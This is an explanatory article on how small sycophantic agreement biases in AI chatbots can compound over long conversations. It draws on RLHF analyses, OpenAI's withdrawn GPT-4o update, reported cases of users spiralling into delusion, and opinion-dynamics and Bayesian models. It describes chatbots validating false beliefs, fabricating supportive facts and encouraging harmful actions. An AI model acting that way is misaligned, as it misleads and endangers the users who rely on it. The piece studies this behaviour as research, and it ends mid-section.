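# How small agreement biases compound across long conversations between people and AI chatbots

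## What does it mean for agreement to compound over a conversation?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The widely used ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models. Their makers train these models on huge amounts of text, then adjust them to give replies people like. The models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy. This bias is usually small in a single reply. But a conversation can run to hundreds of replies, and depending on how the small effects combine, a user who gets a little too much agreement each time may end up believing something that no single reply would have persuaded them of.

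Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate the user more than the evidence warrants. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, because it is often the right answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only agreement where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower definition, the endorsement of a false belief that the user's message reveals. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines replies that affirm the user's actions or self-image, where there may be no fact to check. The study gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong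 in 51% of cases. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that other studies have measured support for the user's political views, or a failure to question how the user frames a problem. A percentage for how sycophantic chatbots are therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these behaviors it measures.

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. The per-turn bias is how much more, on average, a reply pushes towards the user's stated view than a fair reply would.

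### Why training on approval favours agreement

After a language model has learned from text, developers commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns from those choices to score any reply, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

Shapira and colleagues analyse how RLHF changes a model when the people who choose between replies slightly prefer agreement. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a user has made a mistake, and replies that go along with it score slightly higher on average than replies that correct it. Even weak training then makes agreement more common. To measure how often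 scores favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and ran them through publicly available scoring models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, drawing more candidate replies and keeping the top scorer made sycophancy more frequent. On the rest it made sycophancy rarer, so the increase comes from the scores rather than the selection method.

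People's preference for agreement is weaker than is usually thought, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who graded three large collections of human choices. In one, from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, which sampled people across five countries, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often largest where the user was right. The training data could still be a source of bias, though, since a model rewarded for agreeing with people who are right may learn to agree more generally.

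The same researchers found a larger effect after training. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An earlier conversation that revealed something about the user raised it too, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. The researchers tested one reply at a time, so they did not measure drift, but their results suggest that what a user discloses early in a chat can affect how agreeable later replies are.

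On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before release had liked it. Similarly, participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than the alternative and trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. Developers who rely on user ratings to detect sycophancy will probably miss it.

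### Two things that can drift

When people say a conversation is "drifting", they may mean a change in the position the chatbot states in its replies or a change in what the user believes. Much confusion comes from measuring one and drawing conclusions about the other.

The word "stated" matters because a model's final answer can differ from its reasoning. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that under repeated pushback the reasoning can stay correct through all eight turns while the final answer changes to a wrong one. The user reads the answer, so the answer is what matters for their belief.

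A chatbot's stance can shift much more during a conversation than the person's does. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people debated a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot set to argue the opposite side. On a five-point scale of agreement, the chatbot's stance moved by 1.19 points on average, and by 1.48 when it had personal information about the participant. The participants moved by 0.87 and 0.93 respectively, only a little more than the 0.75 in a control group that read a fixed opposing statement instead of chatting. These are absolute changes, so they also include people who simply answered a little differently the second time. Because the chatbot began as an opponent, the experiment does not reproduce the ordinary case in which it agrees from the start.

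*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a chatbot that was more likely to agree than to disagree with users in all 30 decision tasks. Yet the conversations had depolarising effects, whereas someone worried about sycophancy would have expected people to move further in the direction they already leaned.

A user's belief can also change while the chatbot's position stays the same, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes. A user states a hunch, and the chatbot replies with examples that fit it instead of a fair sample of the evidence. A careful reasoner who takes the examples for a fair sample will become more confident than the evidence justifies, even though the chatbot has been equally agreeable throughout. Conversely, a chatbot may abandon a correct answer without changing the belief of a user who was already certain. A test that counts how often chatbots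 give in therefore does not, on its own, show how users' beliefs change.

### One bias, three outcomes

Small pushes on a belief are easier to add up in log-odds than in probability, which is bounded at 0% and 100%. If someone gives a claim probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A belief of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of about 1, and 99% has log-odds of about 4.6. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the log-odds.

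Now take a user who starts at 50% and a chatbot whose every reply pushes 0.05 log-odds towards the view the user has floated. (The example is the author's own arithmetic, with made-up values, and not a measurement.) One such push takes the user from 50% to 51.2%, which nobody would notice. Write L for the total push so far. After each turn,

new L = r × old L + 0.05

and everything depends on r, the share of the old total that survives into the next turn.

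With r = 0.9, a tenth of the total fades each turn. The user may forget, talk to a friend, or slip back towards what they thought before. L climbs until the amount that fades each turn equals the 0.05 that is added, which happens at L = 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so belief levels off near 62%. With r = 1, nothing fades, the pushes add up, and belief reaches 99% after about 92 turns. With r = 1.05, the total grows by 5% each turn on top of the new push, and belief reaches 99% after about 36 turns. This growth could happen if a more convinced user writes more assertively and so draws stronger agreement from the chatbot, which convinces the user further.

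| Turns | A tenth fades each turn | Pushes add | Total also grows 5% a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 55.1% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| 20 | 60.8% | 73.1% | 83.9% |
| 36 | 62.0% | 85.8% | 99.2% |
| 92 | 62.2% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |

Pushes accumulate when they add up over turns, each independent of the earlier ones. They compound when each shift in belief makes the next push larger or more likely. Only the right-hand column shows compounding. The chatbot's initial lean is the same in all three columns, which differ only in the feedback.

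After five turns, the table's three columns are within two percentage points of each other, so they would be hard to tell apart in a short experiment and impossible to tell apart in a single-turn test. The replies would not look alarming either, because even in the compounding case the push on turn 36 is only about 0.28 log-odds. For comparison, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user for whom one ordinary piece of evidence is worth about 0.41.

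The benefit of making each reply less sycophantic also depends on how the pushes combine. With fading, halving the push to 0.025 lowers the level where the belief settles from 62% to 56%. With plain addition, it doubles the time the belief takes to reach 99%, to about 184 turns. With compounding, it increases that time only from 36 turns to 48.

The line between a belief that levels off and one that runs away is less clean in practice than the formula makes it look. If only a hundredth of the total faded each turn, belief would still have a ceiling, but the ceiling would sit above 99%, and the user would pass 99% after about 250 turns. What counts is how long each push lasts compared with the wait for the next one. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a statistical analysis of chat logs that users donated, put the condition in much the same way: influence stacks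 up when the effect of one message outlasts the interval before the next, and the system damps itself when the effect dies away sooner. (They use "compound" for the stacking as well, which is common, and worth watching for.)

### The 2025 reports and the turn to formal models

Interest in how agreement compounds grew sharply in 2025, when newspapers began to describe people who had come to hold false and sometimes dangerous beliefs through long conversations with chatbots. Two of them, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, had no history of mental illness. Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he began discussing with it whether reality is a simulation, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's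 advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, began with a question about the number pi, as Michigan Public (2026) recounts. He exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT over some 300 hours and became convinced that he had found a mathematical formula on which the fate of the world depended. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, writes that Brooks took about three weeks to break free, with help from a rival chatbot, and that OpenAI has acknowledged that safety features can degrade in longer chats.

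By early 2026 the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 such cases. Chandra and colleagues cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Psychiatrists have also begun to publish cases. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He developed severe mania during eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, while the chatbot repeatedly confirmed his delusions.

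These accounts show that such episodes occur, but they are much weaker evidence about the cause. The cases are self-selected, nobody knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly, and the onset of mania can itself drive a person to spend all night at a keyboard. Mehta and colleagues point out that radio and television have long shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. It would be unethical to run an experiment that varied a chatbot's behaviour to see who becomes deluded. That left room for theorists to write down exactly how a user and a chatbot respond to each other and work out whether the ordinary lean towards agreement is enough to produce a spiral.

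One possible source of such theory was opinion dynamics, the study of how opinions change as people influence one another. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces physicists' interest in the field back to the 1970s. A model in this tradition gives each person an opinion, often a number between −1 and 1, and a rule for how contact with others changes it. The model is then used to work out whether the group ends up in consensus, in scattered clusters or in two hostile camps. The method is appealing because it derives a long-run outcome from a rule for one small step. It is less clear that the method suits chatbot conversations, because the field grew up around large groups, where individual quirks average out, and a chat has only two parties, one of which takes much of its position from the other's last message. Some modellers have applied the physics to chats anyway.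 *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) treats the user's opinion as something that can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional. Others start from Bayesian learning and ask what a user who weighs evidence correctly would come to believe if a sycophantic chatbot supplied the evidence.

To help predict when a slight lean towards agreement adds up to a large shift in belief, models of either kind would have to give the size of the push in real conversations and show whether r, as used in the example above, is below or above 1. The value of r is harder to observe than the size of the push.

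## What do averaging models say about one user and one chatbot?

Opinion dynamics can be used to calculate r, the share of the total push that survives from one turn to the next, from quantities that are easier to think about: how much weight the user gives to a reply, how firmly they hold to their original view, and how closely the reply follows what they said. The field's oldest models treat influence as averaging, so a person who hears an opinion moves part of the way towards it. In these models, a chatbot that only repeats the user's opinion can shield it from correction, but the opinion becomes more extreme only if the chatbot exaggerates it.

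### Three ways of averaging opinions

The simplest averaging model carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who described it in 1974. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, trace the idea back to the psychologist John French, who formulated an early version in 1956. Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including their own:

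new xᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the opinions of the n people in the group, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. Take two people on a scale from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), one at 0.6 and the other at −0.2. If each gives their own opinion a weight of 0.75 and the other's a weight of 0.25, their opinions are 0.4 and 0 after one round. The gap between them halves every round, and both approach 0.2. Hegselmann and Krause show that a larger group also approaches consensus if every member gives some weight to every other member.

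Real groups often go on disagreeing. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, allowed for this by adding anchoring, the pull of a person's original opinion:

new xᵢ = λᵢ × (wᵢ₁x₁ + … + wᵢₙxₙ) + (1 − λᵢ) × (xᵢ at the start)

The number λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the person's susceptibility to influence. At 1 the formula is the same as DeGroot's, and at 0 the person never changes their opinion. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example from later work by Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without anchoring, the same weights would bring all four to agreement. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) cites an assessment that this is the only model of its kind that researchers have tested in a consistent series of experiments on people.

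In bounded confidence models, people ignore views that are too far from their own. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, credits two groups who presented the idea independently in 2000: Krause and Hegselmann, and Deffuant and colleagues. In Hegselmann and Krause's version,

new xᵢ = the plain average of all opinions within a distance d of xᵢ

The version by Deffuant and colleagues is closer to a conversation because people meet two at a time. If their opinions are within a set distance d of each other, each person moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the other. Otherwise, neither moves. When d is small, a large group splits into clusters that no longer influence one another.

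An average can never lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so in all three models nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) states this as a formal property of the first two models, so they cannot reproduce any discussion in which opinions leave the starting range. If this property applied directly to a chat, a user who began more convinced than the chatbot could not become more convinced.

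But that conclusion depends on what the chatbot puts into its replies. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) distinguishes between the attitude a person holds and the message they send, and points out that DeGroot's model treats them as the same. A sycophantic chatbot breaks this assumption because its message depends partly on the user's opinion.

### One user and one chatbot

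The two-party model that follows is the author's own illustration, with made-up values. Let x be the user's current opinion, on the scale from −1 to 1, and x0 the opinion they started with. Let m be the chatbot's unbiased position, meaning what it would reply if the user had revealed no view. The reply, y, is a mixture:

y = (1 − s)m + s·g·x

The degree of sycophancy, s, runs from 0 for a chatbot that ignores the user's view to 1 for one that only reflects it. The factor g is exaggeration. At g = 1 the chatbot reflects the user's view at its actual strength, and at g = 2 it states the view twice as strongly. The user then updates as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with the chatbot as the only other party:

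x' = (1 − a − b)x + a·y + b·x0

where x' is the user's opinion after the turn, a is the weight they give to the reply and b is the strength of anchoring. Putting the first formula into the second gives

x' = [1 − b − a(1 − s·g)]x + a(1 − s)m + b·x0

The expression in square brackets is r. It contains the product s·g, called the loop gain, which is how much of a small shift in the user's belief returns to the user in the chatbot's reply. If the loop gain is 0.6 and the user's opinion rises by 0.1, the opinion expressed in the next reply rises by 0.06.

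Plain mirroring is the case g = 1. If the chatbot only mirrors (s = 1), a user at 0.2 hears 0.2, and averaging the two leaves the user at 0.2 however long the conversation runs. If the chatbot mirrors only in part, the user's opinion settles between the chatbot's unbiased position, m, and the user's starting point, x0, at an average that weights them in the proportion a(1 − s) to b.

Mirroring can still do harm, because it takes the place of correction. Suppose a = 0.1, b = 0.02, m = 0 and x0 = 0.2. A chatbot with no sycophancy brings the user down from 0.20 to 0.03. With s = 0.6 the user ends at 0.07, and with full mirroring they stay at 0.20. An experimenter who only compared the user's opinion before and after the chat would find no effect from full mirroring. To measure the effect of sycophancy, they would also need to know where the user would have ended up with a chatbot that had none.

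For the opinion to run away, r has to be above 1. That happens when a·s·g is greater than a + b, or

s·g > 1 + b/a

With the values above, the threshold is 1.2, so a chatbot with s = 0.6 would have to restate the user's view at more than twice its strength to cross it. The threshold includes the extra b/a because the exaggeration has to overcome anchoring as well as the part of the reply that does not follow the user. The table keeps s at 0.6 and varies g, except in the first row, where the chatbot is fair.

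| Loop gain (s·g) | g | After 5 turns | After 100 turns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fair chatbot) | – | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 1.14 | 1.9 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 1.26 | 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.91 | no ceiling |

At a loop gain of 0.9, the user still becomes more moderate even though the chatbot exaggerates their view by half, because 40% of every reply comes from the unbiased position. At gains between 1 and 1.2, the user becomes more extreme, but only up to a limit. Above 1.2, the only limit comes from the scale, not the formula. If no reply can be stronger than 1, the user in the last row levels off at 0.87, where anchoring balances the strongest possible reply. Nonlinear models such as the one in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* have limits of this kind built in.

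The threshold depends on the user as much as on the chatbot. If the user's anchoring were half as strong (b = 0.01), the threshold would fall to 1.1, and the chatbot in the third row would also produce a runaway. To name a level of sycophancy that is safe for everyone, a developer would need to know how weakly anchored the most impressionable users are.

The model also explains how a chatbot can be both sycophantic and moderating. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found this combination in a chatbot about as sycophantic as the average of 54 others. Any loop gain below 1 would produce this result if the unbiased position is moderate, but other explanations fit the finding equally well.

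There is little evidence on how large g is. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that some language models overstate a numerical belief when they put it into words, and that OpenAI's models do so in both directions. But those beliefs were assigned to the models themselves, whereas the threshold depends on how strongly chatbots restate a user's belief.

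Bounded confidence changes the result for users who start far from the chatbot's unbiased position. Take a user at 0.6 who ignores any reply more than 0.3 away from their own view. A fair chatbot replies at 0, so the user ignores it and stays at 0.6. A chatbot with s = 0.6 and g = 1 replies at 0.36, which is near enough for the user to consider, and over a long conversation the user comes down to 0.2. So if people do ignore distant views, a moderately sycophantic chatbot would correct some of them better than a fair one.

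The evidence that people behave as bounded confidence predicts is mixed. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment on wealth redistribution in which people moved closer to a discussion partner they already felt close to. In another experiment, by Chacoma and Zanette (2015), people stated an opinion and how confident they were, saw someone else's opinion, and could then revise their own. Most often they kept their original opinion. The choice to keep it, compromise or adopt the other person's opinion depended on the difference in confidence between the two people, while the distance between their opinions had no clear effect.

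### Why five turns are not enough

As in the earlier log-odds example, short tests have trouble showing whether a user is heading for a limit. After five turns, the users in the last two rows of the table are only about 0.01 apart, although only one of them is heading for a limit. Converted to the same scale, that gap is about a thirtieth of the average change among people who just read a fixed statement in the debate experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

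The same pattern appears with other values, because opinion changes slowly whenever r is close to 1, and r is close to 1 on both sides of the threshold. In the third row r is 0.994, so the user needs about 115 turns to cover half the distance to their final opinion. Conversations just above and just below the threshold therefore look alike for longest, although they are the ones that most need to be told apart.

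A short test could do better by measuring the chatbot's reply instead of the user's belief. A researcher could send a chatbot the same question many times, vary only how strongly the user leans, and record how far the position in the reply moves. The slope of that relationship is the loop gain, and one turn is enough to estimate it. The weights a and b would have to come from experiments on people. The estimates would need to be accurate, since the loop gain in the third row is only 5% below the threshold for a runaway. They would also hold for a long conversation only if none of the quantities changed during it, which a single-turn test cannot check.

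### A recommender that adapts to its user

Before chatbots were common, researchers had already modelled a program that adjusts what it shows to one person's reactions. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, describe a user who reads a news site with a recommender system, the software that chooses which articles to offer. Every article takes one of two positions on an issue, p = +1 or p = −1. In the letters used above, the user's opinion changes with each article according to

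x' = (1 − a − b)x + a·p + b·x0

which is the update from the two-party model with an article in place of the reply. The user clicks on the article with probability

½ + ½·x·p

so someone at 0.3 clicks on 65% of the articles in favour and 35% of those against. The recommender keeps count. At each step it offers the position with the better click rate so far with probability 1 − ε, and the other position with probability ε. When ε is one half, the choice is random.

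In the model, every headline changes the user's opinion by the same rule, whether or not they click on it. Their preference for news they agree with affects only what they click, so any lasting lean in their opinion comes from the recommendations.

In simulations, the recommender nearly always ended up favouring one side. The user's average opinion then settles at

[b·x0 ± a(1 − 2ε)]/(a + b)

with a plus if the recommender favours articles in support and a minus if it favours articles against. Rossi and colleagues define opinion distortion as the difference between this value and the one that random recommendations would produce, which comes to ± a(1 − 2ε)/(a + b). One of their simulated users has a = b = 0.15 and starts at 0.30. Their formulas give the following results for this user when the recommender favours the supporting side:

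| ε | Long-run opinion | Opinion distortion | Share of articles clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 0.15 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 77% |

The same user can also end up at −0.30 if early clicks happen to favour the other side. With ε at 0.05, only users who start above 0.9 or below −0.9 are certain to get recommendations that match their original view.

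An averaging rule makes opinions more extreme here because the articles lie at the ends of the scale. The recommender responds to a lean of 0.3 with articles at 1. A chatbot can reply with any strength of opinion, so it may mirror a tentative hunch with tentative agreement, or exaggerate as the recommender does by calling the hunch a breakthrough. If it exaggerates, the user's opinion will rise even if they give every reply the same weight.

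In the original model, feedback keeps the recommender pushing the user towards one side, but the push does not grow as the opinion does. Once the recommender favours a side, it offers that side 95% of the time, whether the user's opinion is 0.3 or 0.6. In the example, r is 0.70, well below 1, and the opinion levels off within a few dozen articles. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), which extends the model to many users, describes the original result as a feedback loop that accelerates radicalisation, but the equations support a weaker claim. A chatbot whose praise rises with the user's enthusiasm could have a larger effect, because the user's opinion would affect the size of the push as well as its direction.

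A chatbot also adapts faster than the recommender, which has to infer the user's lean from many clicks and sometimes gets it wrong. A chatbot can detect that lean from the first message, so it is much less likely to push a user who mildly supports something into opposing it.

Clicks and distortion rise together in the table, and Rossi and colleagues show that the relation between them does not depend on ε. For a given user, a news site therefore cannot reduce the distortion by adding randomness without also losing clicks. Chatbot developers may not face the same trade-off between approval and accuracy, because approval seems to rise with agreement only up to a point, while clicks in the recommender model keep rising with distortion. People tend to rate sycophantic replies highly, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that a version of its chatbot made much more sycophantic than existing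 models scored lower on usefulness and enjoyment.

Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the user's friends and other sources of news, and that a real recommender draws on the behaviour of many users. A person alone with a chatbot for weeks may fit the single-user assumption better than a newspaper reader does. Later researchers have built on the model. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) examines when a recommender designed to optimise a long-term goal produces well-behaved opinions across a network of users. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, give the user some awareness of what is happening and show that people who cut back on recommended content can limit or prevent the shift in their opinions. In the formula for distortion, halving the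 weight that the user in the example gives each article likewise reduces the distortion, from 0.45 to 0.30.

### What averaging leaves out

Averaging models describe a person by a single number, their opinion, and don't represent how sure they are of it. Suppose two people each think a claim is 70% likely. Averaging leaves both at 70%. But if each started at 50% and reached 70% on separate evidence, combining that evidence with Bayes' rule takes both to 84%. Agreement has made them more confident, though neither heard an opinion stronger than their own. A sycophantic chatbot mostly agrees with the user, and in an averaging model, agreement with a view the user already holds has no effect.

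The weights can partly represent confidence, since a person who is sure of something gives less weight to what others say. But fixed weights can't capture changes in confidence during a conversation. Hegselmann and Krause give an example of two people, one of whom never changes their view while the other listens less and less. If the listener gives the other person a weight of 1/t in round t (a half in round 2, a third in round 3 and so on), they still eventually adopt the other person's view completely. If the weight is 1/t², they move only halfway. Predicting where a long conversation ends therefore requires knowing how quickly the user is becoming more set in their view.

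*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* derives such a changing weight from a learning rule. If a belief rests on a certain amount of evidence, one update has the same form as the Friedkin–Johnsen formula, and the weight on a new message is the message's strength divided by the total evidence so far. If a user has received fifty supportive replies and counts each as evidence, a doctor or friend would then find it hard to change the user's mind in one conversation.

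Averaging models also leave out the reasons behind people's opinions. Starnini and colleagues describe a model by Mäs and Flache in which a person's opinion is the balance of the arguments they hold. Someone with three arguments for a claim and two against has an opinion of 0.2. If they talk to another person at 0.2 and learn a new supporting argument that replaces one of their opposing ones, they move to 0.6, even though neither person exaggerated. Chatbots rarely agree without adding a reason, so a reply that matches the user's position exactly can still make the user's opinion more extreme.

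Starnini and colleagues class this as directional updating, in which a message in favour of a claim moves the listener further in favour, wherever they already stand. The other two basic ways they list for a message to change an opinion are moving the listener towards its position and moving them away from it. Only directional updating lets people grow more extreme from hearing their own view repeated. Plain mirroring is therefore harmless if the user only moves towards the position in the reply, which they already hold, but it makes their view more extreme if they treat the reply as fresh support.

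André Martins's 2008 model combines directional updating with confidence. Each person holds a probability that one of two options is right, but other people see only which option they favour. Whenever someone sees another person favour an option, their log-odds move towards it by a fixed step. Twenty replies that side with the user therefore move the user's log-odds twenty steps, however mild each reply is, and the user's confidence can keep rising towards certainty. The step is larger when the user thinks the chatbot is more likely to pick the right option. If a chatbot sides with whoever is talking to it, its choice carries little information, and a user who does not realise this will take steps that are far too large.

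## Can a rational user be led to certainty in a false belief?

Yes, a person who weighs every message correctly by Bayes' rule can still become certain of a falsehood if they misunderstand how the chatbot chooses its replies and mistake its agreement for independent evidence. Two papers from 2026 explain how this can happen. In both, as in Martins's model, a supportive message makes the user more confident even if they already agree with it. Unlike in Martins's model, the chatbot's messages depend on what the user has just said.

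### A conversation in four steps

Chandra and colleagues take a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user begins at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the answers, picking it at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who gives the false answer a 30% chance voices it 30% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks at two facts, which Chandra and colleagues compare to the day's headlines. Each fact points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
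3. The bot reports a fact. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, and truthfully reports one of the two at random. With probability π it is sycophantic, and reports whatever most supports the answer the user just voiced, making something up if neither fact will do.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is always impartial.

The bot has no preferred answer. It backs whatever the user said last, so a lasting false belief is a by-product of the exchange.

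Each report that points to the false answer multiplies the user's odds on that answer by 1.5, because such a report is 1.5 times as likely if the answer is right (3/5) as if it is wrong (2/5). Each report that points the other way divides the odds by 1.5, so opposite reports cancel and only the net number matters. A user who starts at 50% confidence in the false answer reaches 98.9% after receiving 11 more reports for it than against it, and 99.2% when the difference is 12. Chandra and colleagues count a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if a user reaches 99% confidence in the false answer at any point within 100 rounds.

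Each report shifts the user's log-odds by 0.41. When the user voices the false answer, a sycophantic reply moves them 0.41 towards it, while an impartial reply moves them 0.08 away on average. The difference is 0.49, so a bot with π = 0.1 has a per-turn bias of about 0.05 in those rounds. That is about the same size as the push in the earlier example of fading, adding and compounding.

### How often users become certain of the false answer

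Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With an impartial bot (π = 0), very few users became certain of the false answer, because that took an unlucky run of misleading facts. The rate of false certainty was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1, where the replies contain no information about the truth. In a sample of ten conversations at π = 0.8, some users quickly became nearly certain of the true answer and others of the false one. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reimplemented the model and ran it for 50 rounds, half as many as the original. He found rates of 44.5% at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1, so with a very sycophantic bot the first half of the conversation seems to determine the outcome.

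The model is simple enough to solve exactly if the conversation can go on without limit. When the user gives the false answer probability q, the chance that the next reply supports it is

0.4 × (1 − π) + π × q

The table is the author's own calculation from this formula.

| π | Next reply supports the false answer, user at 50% | Same, user at 99% | Users who ever reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |
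| 0.1 | 41% | 46% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 70% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 87% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

This is compounding even though every step is the same size, because the stronger the user's belief, the more likely the next step is to go the same way. For a user near 50%, r is about 1 + 0.2π, which is above 1 for any amount of sycophancy. The compounding stops once the user voices the same answer nearly every time, because supportive replies can't become much more frequent. From then on, the log-odds rise by a steady amount per turn. Compounding matters most for which answer an undecided user moves toward.

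In the row for π = 0.1, even a user who is 99% sure of the false answer still gets more replies against it than for it, so most users who reach 99% will drift back. The definition of a catastrophic spiral still includes them because a person might act on the belief while they hold it, for example by cancelling a vaccination. The rise at π = 0.1 therefore comes mostly from users who are certain only temporarily.

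Chandra and colleagues explain the result at π = 1 by saying that the user ends up believing whichever answer they expressed first. That is only a tendency, because the user picks an answer again each round. A user who expresses the false answer first is 60% confident in it after one reply and, by the same calculation, ends up certain of it about 74% of the time.

To separate sycophancy from plain unreliability, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that errs at random. With probability π, it makes a claim for either side regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every π above 0. When a user starts at 50%, both bots are equally likely to support the false answer in their first reply. At π = 0.5 both do so 45% of the time, yet in the long run 31% of users become certain of the false answer with the sycophantic bot and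 9% with the erratic one. At π = 1 the figures within 100 rounds are about 50% and 23%. The whole difference comes from the feedback between the user's opinion and the sycophantic bot's replies, since the effects of the erratic bot's claims only accumulate.

With an impartial bot, the odds on the false answer rise by a factor of 1.5 in 40% of rounds and fall to two thirds of their previous value in the other 60%. The average factor is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so the average odds across many users stay at their starting value of 1. If more than one user in 99 reached odds of 99 to 1 and stopped there, the average would exceed 1. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and is right about their source therefore becomes 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. Any higher rate in the table comes from the user's false assumption in step 4. "Ideal", in the paper's title, refers only to how this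 user reasons, not to whether they trust the right source.

π is hard to estimate for real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues put it at roughly 50–70%, based on a study by Fanous and colleagues. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that the study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases and a switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a chatbot without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, and a version told to put accuracy before agreement did so 54.8% of the time. If a fair chatbot would have agreed in half the cases, these figures correspond to a π of about 0.43 and 0.10. In the model, the long-run rate rises from about 6% at π = 0.15 to about 40% at π = 0.7, a range too wide to serve as a forecast.

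### Why the average user does not move

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths describe sycophancy differently in *A Rational Analysis*. Their chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, rather than looking for the most flattering fact.

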